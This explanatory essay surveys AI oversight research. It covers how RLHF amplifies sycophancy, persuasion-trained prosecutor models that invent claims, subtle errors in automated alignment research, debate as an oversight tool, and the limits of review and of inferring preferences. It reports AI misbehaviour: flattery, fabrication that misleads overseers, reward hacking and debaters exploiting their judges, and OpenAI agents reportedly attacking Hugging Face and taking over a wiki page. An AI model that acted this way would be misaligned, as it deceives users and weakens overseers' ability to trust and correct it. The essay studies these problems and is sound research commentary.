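Training on approval can make a model more likely to agree with a user who is wrong. OpenAI met this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains when training increases such agreement, using an idealised version of RLHF. In this version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's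 reward and *β* is how strongly training favours higher-reward answers, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose that before training, a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time and otherwise corrects it. If agreeing earns one point more than correcting, the trained model will agree 40% of the time when *β* is 1, 65% when it is 2 and 83% when it is 3. If correcting earns one point more, agreement falls to 8% when *β* is 1. Training therefore makes whichever response earns more reward more common, but it could not increase agreement in a model that never agreed with false beliefs.

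Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models score agreement or correction higher. They had several models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts containing a mistake. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. So human feedback rewarded the truth more often than not, but a laboratory can't tell where it does without already knowing the right answers.

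Raters might favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. A laboratory could help with shared mistakes by having someone other than the user rate the answers, but this would do little if raters favour agreement because it seems kind. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing agreement. They haven't tested the penalty, and it requires a reliable way to detect when a model is endorsing a false belief.

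Rewarding persuasion directly can lead models to fabricate claims. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in cases from historical London trial records. The models were rewarded for how far they moved a juror, played by another model, towards conviction. Against a sceptical juror, the prosecutors invented about one claim per case before training and more than six after 100 training steps. Honest tactics such as logical argument also moved the juror, but the reward didn't distinguish them from dishonest ones.

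The prosecutors also became worse at recognising what they had made up, so a system can mislead its overseers without intending to. Real people might have been harder to fool than this juror. The best remedy that Wei and colleagues tried combined guidance on honest persuasion, a few good examples and a penalty for dishonest tactics.

### Errors that reviewers do not notice

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) considers what happens when AI agents do the research on whether the next AI system is safe. Its argument doesn't depend on the agents trying to sabotage anything.

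Some tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgment on them is systematically wrong. Deciding what an honesty test on today's model implies about a much more capable one is probably such a task, and judging whether an AI system will serve people's needs over many years seems to be another. Recognising a bus in a photograph is not, because people do it reliably even though they would struggle to define what a bus looks like.

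Suppose an agent's research contains 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. After review, 10 obvious and 90 subtle errors remain. If the laboratory then trains the agent to avoid what reviewers objected to, its next batch of research will look cleaner but may contain nearly as many subtle errors. Agents can also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested.

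Correct pieces of research can still add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is 10%. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share assumptions too.

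Human research contains errors of both kinds, and science usually corrects them eventually. Physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. But if a safety assessment is wrong, the first clear evidence may be the harm done by the system it approved. Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument rather than a new experiment, and it applies most strongly to harm that people can't undo. If a model explains code badly, users can complain and the laboratory can fix the model.

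### Helping people judge

The best reply is that people can have help judging. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Proponents hope that a flaw is much easier to recognise once the opposing system has pointed it out.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer didn't help (accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%). When several people voted after a debate and the researchers weighted their votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

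This is real progress, but guessing between the two possible answers would have been right half the time. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that rise was not statistically significant. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance.

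A simpler arrangement may be enough for some tasks. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed an answer, a second criticised it and a weaker model judged it. The critic made the judge more accurate in three of five combinations of models, mostly by stopping it from accepting wrong answers. One critique provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and when the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, and all the tasks were coding or logic problems with definite answers.

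Laboratories can also use debate in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Carro et al., 2026) reports a first piece of evidence that this reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI model's feedback. It also cites work in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge, so the judge's verdict can itself become a target for reward hacking.

Another approach is to split a hard question into easier ones. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method that reduces a complex disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can check. For example, a laboratory might replace "does this tutoring system help children?" with questions about the children's test results, what they remember after a month and whether they still enjoy learning. Bowkis and colleagues consider this useful if people judge the smaller questions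 more reliably than the original, but some of those will still need judgment. Someone also has to combine the answers, which is difficult when they depend on the same assumptions.

Debate may be least useful on questions about human needs. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges tended to be more accurate when they relied on physical or concrete evidence, though the samples were small. There is much more evidence of this kind about whether a program runs than about whether people will be glad in ten years that they let a machine do a task for them.

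### More work than people can review

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an idea of how much work there is to check. By mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every eight-hour day a person worked. Before June, the agents had run for less time in total than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures running time rather than productivity, so an hour an agent spends on a bad idea counts as much as an hour that leads to a discovery.

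Even so, it is nearly 25 agent-hours for each human workday. A researcher who spent two hours a day on review would have just under five minutes for each agent-hour. That may be enough for routine work, but probably not for an unfamiliar experiment that took all day.

Reviewing a random sample works well for common faults that reviewers recognise. As a rule of thumb, if *n* randomly chosen changes contain no recognisable fault, the laboratory can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in *n* of all its changes have one. After 300 clean reviews, the limit is 1%, which could still allow almost 1,000 faulty changes in a loop that makes 100,000. If one of the 100,000 is disastrous, the sample has a 0.3% chance of including it.

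The rule says nothing about faults that reviewers don't recognise. Suppose 1% of a very large number of changes are faulty, and a reviewer examines 300 of them:

| Share of faults that the reviewer recognises | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 0% | 0% |

Some losses don't appear in any single change. If each of 200 changes makes a program 0.5% harder to read, a reviewer could reasonably approve every one, and the program would end up about 2.7 times as hard to read. Comparing the latest version with one from 200 rounds earlier would reveal the loss.

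Early samples can also make later rounds look better than they are. Suppose an evaluator accepts every real improvement and wrongly accepts 5% of other proposals. When half of all proposals are real improvements, about 5% of the accepted changes are false improvements. Once the easy improvements run out and only 5% of proposals are real, that share rises to about 49%, even though the evaluator's error rates have not changed.

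*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern in mathematical problem-solving. The more attempts a model needed before a checker accepted an answer, the more likely that answer was to be wrong. Human evaluators found that the share of false passes rose with the number of attempts, from 28% to 35% and then 49%. AI judges underestimated how often the checker was wrong.

A laboratory can check more work by running as many AI reviewers as it can afford, but those reviewers are rarely independent. If they were, and each was right at least two-thirds of the time, Lu's formula gives a majority vote of *N* reviewers at most an e^(−*N*/18) chance of being wrong, which is below 5% for 55 reviewers. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, tested ten panels of three. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more often than the best single judge,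 because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes.

A good arrangement would probably use AI critics for routine work and save people's time for changes to the score, changes the laboratory can't undo, and comparisons across many rounds. If people still can't keep up, the laboratory can accept fewer changes, because nothing technical forces a loop to run faster than people can review it.

### The same behaviour fits different values

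Even overseers with time to study everything people do would not know for certain what those people value. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a strong version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018).

Consider a programmer who never reads a model's explanations of the code it writes. Reading one costs her 1 unit of effort now, and understanding the code benefits her later. Here are two possible accounts of why she skips it:

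| Account | Later benefit | Weight she gives to it today | Benefit minus cost, as she weighs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| She mainly values speed and plans well | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| She values understanding but neglects the future | 3 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

Both accounts predict that she skips the explanation, but how the laboratory should improve the model depends on which account is true. If she mainly values speed, the laboratory should drop the explanations. If she neglects the future, it should keep them and make them quicker to read, because reading them would leave her 2 units better off.

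The laboratory could learn more by asking her today whether she wants explanations next week. She will decline if she mainly values speed and accept if she neglects the future, because the drawback and the benefit are now both in the future and she discounts them equally. But if she accepts and then skips the explanations when they arrive, she might be neglecting the future, or she might simply enjoy making plans to improve herself. Further questions could distinguish these two possibilities, but other interpretations would still fit her answers.

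Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any behaviour is compatible with any set of values, given some way of making decisions, possibly a very strange one. Even a complete record of what someone would do in every situation therefore does not determine their values.

Scientists usually choose between rival explanations by preferring the simplest, but that doesn't work here. On one very simple account, the programmer is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what she does. On another, she values the opposite and always makes the worst possible choice. Each account needs little more than a description of her behaviour, so either could be simpler than an account that any friend of hers would recognise.

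In practice, people understand each other fairly well because they share assumptions about what counts as a mistake. They usually take regret as a sign that someone chose badly, and trust a calm decision more than one made in anger. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because watching behaviour can't establish them. Inverse reward design also relies on a normative assumption about how people choose scores.

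A laboratory can write down its normative assumptions and let others dispute them. It might state that plans made in advance count for more than choices made on the spot, and the programmer could object that she didn't know last week how busy she would be today. Stating assumptions openly is a good practical reply to the theorem, because nobody needs to consider every strange account of a person's values to help them. But people disagree about some normative assumptions, such as how far to protect adults from their own choices, and more data about behaviour won't settle those disagreements.

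### When people's needs conflict

Even if overseers knew exactly what everyone valued, they would have to choose between people. Suppose a laboratory can direct its next round of improvement at medical research, tutoring or help in the home, and three equally large groups rank these uses differently:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Medical research | Tutoring | Home help |
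| Parents | Tutoring | Home help | Medical research |
| Carers | Home help | Medical research | Tutoring |

Two of the three groups prefer medical research to tutoring, two prefer tutoring to home help, and two prefer home help to medical research. The majority's preferences are therefore circular, although each group's ranking is consistent.

A self-improvement loop could follow that circle. If the current version specialises in medical research, two-thirds of people would vote to replace it with one that specialises in home help. Two-thirds would then prefer a tutoring version, and after that two-thirds would prefer to return to medical research, so three popular changes would leave the loop where it started. If the laboratory stopped after a fixed number of votes, whoever set the order of the votes would have decided the outcome.

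The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this isn't just a defect of majority voting. Suppose a rule turns individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking without circles, and works whatever those rankings are. Arrow's theorem says that it can't also meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
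- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

The theorem shows that no rule meets the conditions for every possible set of rankings. This doesn't mean that cycles are common, nor that collective choice is arbitrary or democracy impossible, as people sometimes conclude. If people could arrange the options along a line, such as from least to most automation, and each preferred options closer to their favourite, majority voting wouldn't produce cycles.

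The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings alone. Suppose people instead score each option from 0 to 10 by how strongly they want it. Patients give medical research 10, tutoring 8 and home help 0; parents give them 0, 10 and 3; and carers give them 5, 4 and 10. Tutoring wins with 22 points, against 15 for research and 13 for home help. But adding the scores works only if a patient's 10 means as much as a parent's 10, and everyone has a reason to exaggerate. The scores also measure preferences rather than needs, and a patient's need for treatment may matter more than a parent's strong wish for a tutor.

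Training on many people's feedback already combines their views somehow, so laboratories can't avoid the problem by declining to pick a voting rule. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023 that standard methods of learning from comparisons implicitly use the Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it. In the example, all three uses would tie. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should instead use social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, to decide who gives feedback, in what form and how to combine it. That would at least make the rule a deliberate choice that people could criticise.

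In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences represent human values poorly, and that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role and negotiated by the people it affects. Patients, parents and carers might all agree that an AI tutor shouldn't flatter its pupils and that a medical assistant shouldn't hide risks, even though they rank the two services differently.

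Negotiating standards for each AI role is promising because people often agree on how someone should do a job while disagreeing about which jobs matter most. But it is incomplete because it leaves that disagreement unresolved. Good standards for tutors and medical assistants, for example, don't determine how much computing power each should get. Guaranteeing each group a minimum would reduce the conflict, but somebody would still have to set that minimum. The people negotiating may also have very unequal power.

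### Systems that change what people want

An AI system that millions of people use every day can change their values while its overseers are still trying to identify and combine them. A self-improvement loop that scores each version of the system by how satisfied its users are might then keep a version that makes people easier to satisfy.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues studied how to define alignment when people's values can change and AI can influence them. The difficulty is deciding which values to use as the standard. The invented numbers in the table rate each outcome by a person's present values and by the values they would have afterwards.

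| What happens | By present values | By later values |
|---|---|---|
| A companion app helps a woman see her friends | 8 | 8 |
| The app keeps her talking to it instead | 3 | 9 |
| A child spends his afternoons playing games | 5 | 5 |
| The child takes music lessons instead | 2 | 9 |

If the system goes by people's later values, it will keep the woman talking, because she would come to prefer that. If it goes by their present values, it will help her see her friends but won't offer the child music lessons. The numbers follow the same pattern in both cases, yet most people would call the first change manipulation and the second education. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible definitions of alignment and found that each one either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be very useful.

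It may be better to judge how a system influences people than to compare the results. A laboratory could forbid deception, require the system to disclose what it is trying to change, and ask for people's consent in advance. Wei and colleagues similarly sort 42 persuasion strategies into 31 acceptable and 11 unacceptable ones. Such rules would prevent much manipulation, but the companion app might influence people without ever lying or threatening, simply by being pleasant company every evening.

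This kind of influence is also hard for overseers to notice, because people who come to want whatever the system provides will rate it more highly and have nothing to complain about. An audit would have to compare users' current wants with what they said they wanted before they started, or with the wants of similar people who hadn't used the system. Someone would still have to decide whether the difference had left users worse off.

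### The overseers' own aims

Overseers' salaries, investors and competitors can pull a self-improvement loop away from users' needs even if everyone involved means well. Suppose two laboratories could each spend three months finding out which needs their models neglect. If both do, each gets a result worth 8. If only one does, it loses customers and gets 3, while its rival gets 10. If neither does, each gets 5. Whatever the other laboratory decides, each does better by skipping the check, so both get 5 when they could have had 8.

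This can happen even if the managers aren't selfish, because they may sincerely believe that their rival would serve people worse and that falling behind would therefore harm users. The numbers are invented, though, and a laboratory could gain customers by being more careful than its rivals.

In 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August, it restricted work on its Astra model because of early signs of dangerous hacking ability. The following week, Astra-class models received 59.2% less computing power for reinforcement learning, but other models received 17.2% more, which offset about 85% of the reduction. OpenAI notes that computing power "remains valuable and flexible" when new controls are introduced. The restriction may well have made research safer, but it did little to reduce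 total training.

People outside a laboratory also depend on what it chooses to tell them. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had failed to disclose another incident, in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki page.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the worry from laboratories to society. Companies and governments look after people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to human needs, and people could lose influence without any AI system seizing power. For example, a laboratory that sold mainly to other companies' AI agents would hear little from human customers.

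This is an argument about incentives, and nobody has measured how strong the effect would be. People would still have votes, property and legal rights, and retired people in many democracies keep considerable political influence even though they no longer work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues could answer that those protections depend on institutions that have always needed human cooperation.

The best way to counter competitive pressure is to change what laboratories gain by giving in to it. If a law or a binding agreement required both laboratories in the example to do the three-month check, each would get 8. Outside evaluators could also report incidents that a company would prefer to keep quiet. OpenAI itself says the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. People would learn from such disclosures how fast a loop is running, but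 they would need some further power to change its purpose.

### Better tools or a decision

Better tools could help most with the problems of approval and review capacity. Critics, debates and well-chosen samples already help where someone can eventually establish the right answer, and they will probably improve. They help less when the question is what makes an answer good. People would also still have to decide how fast a self-improvement loop may run and how much to spend looking for rare disasters.

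When a person's preferences can't be identified, someone has to make a moral decision about which of that person's choices count as mistakes. Better evidence can rule out some accounts of what the person values, but it can't supply the standard for calling a choice a mistake.

Conflicting needs require a political decision. A survey could count the patients, parents and carers and measure how strongly they feel, but the laboratory or a government would still have to choose whose needs come first.

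An AI's influence on its users and its overseers' own aims require moral and political decisions. Researchers can build tools that detect deception or measure how a product changes its users, but people must still decide which changes are acceptable and who can overrule a laboratory that profits from them.
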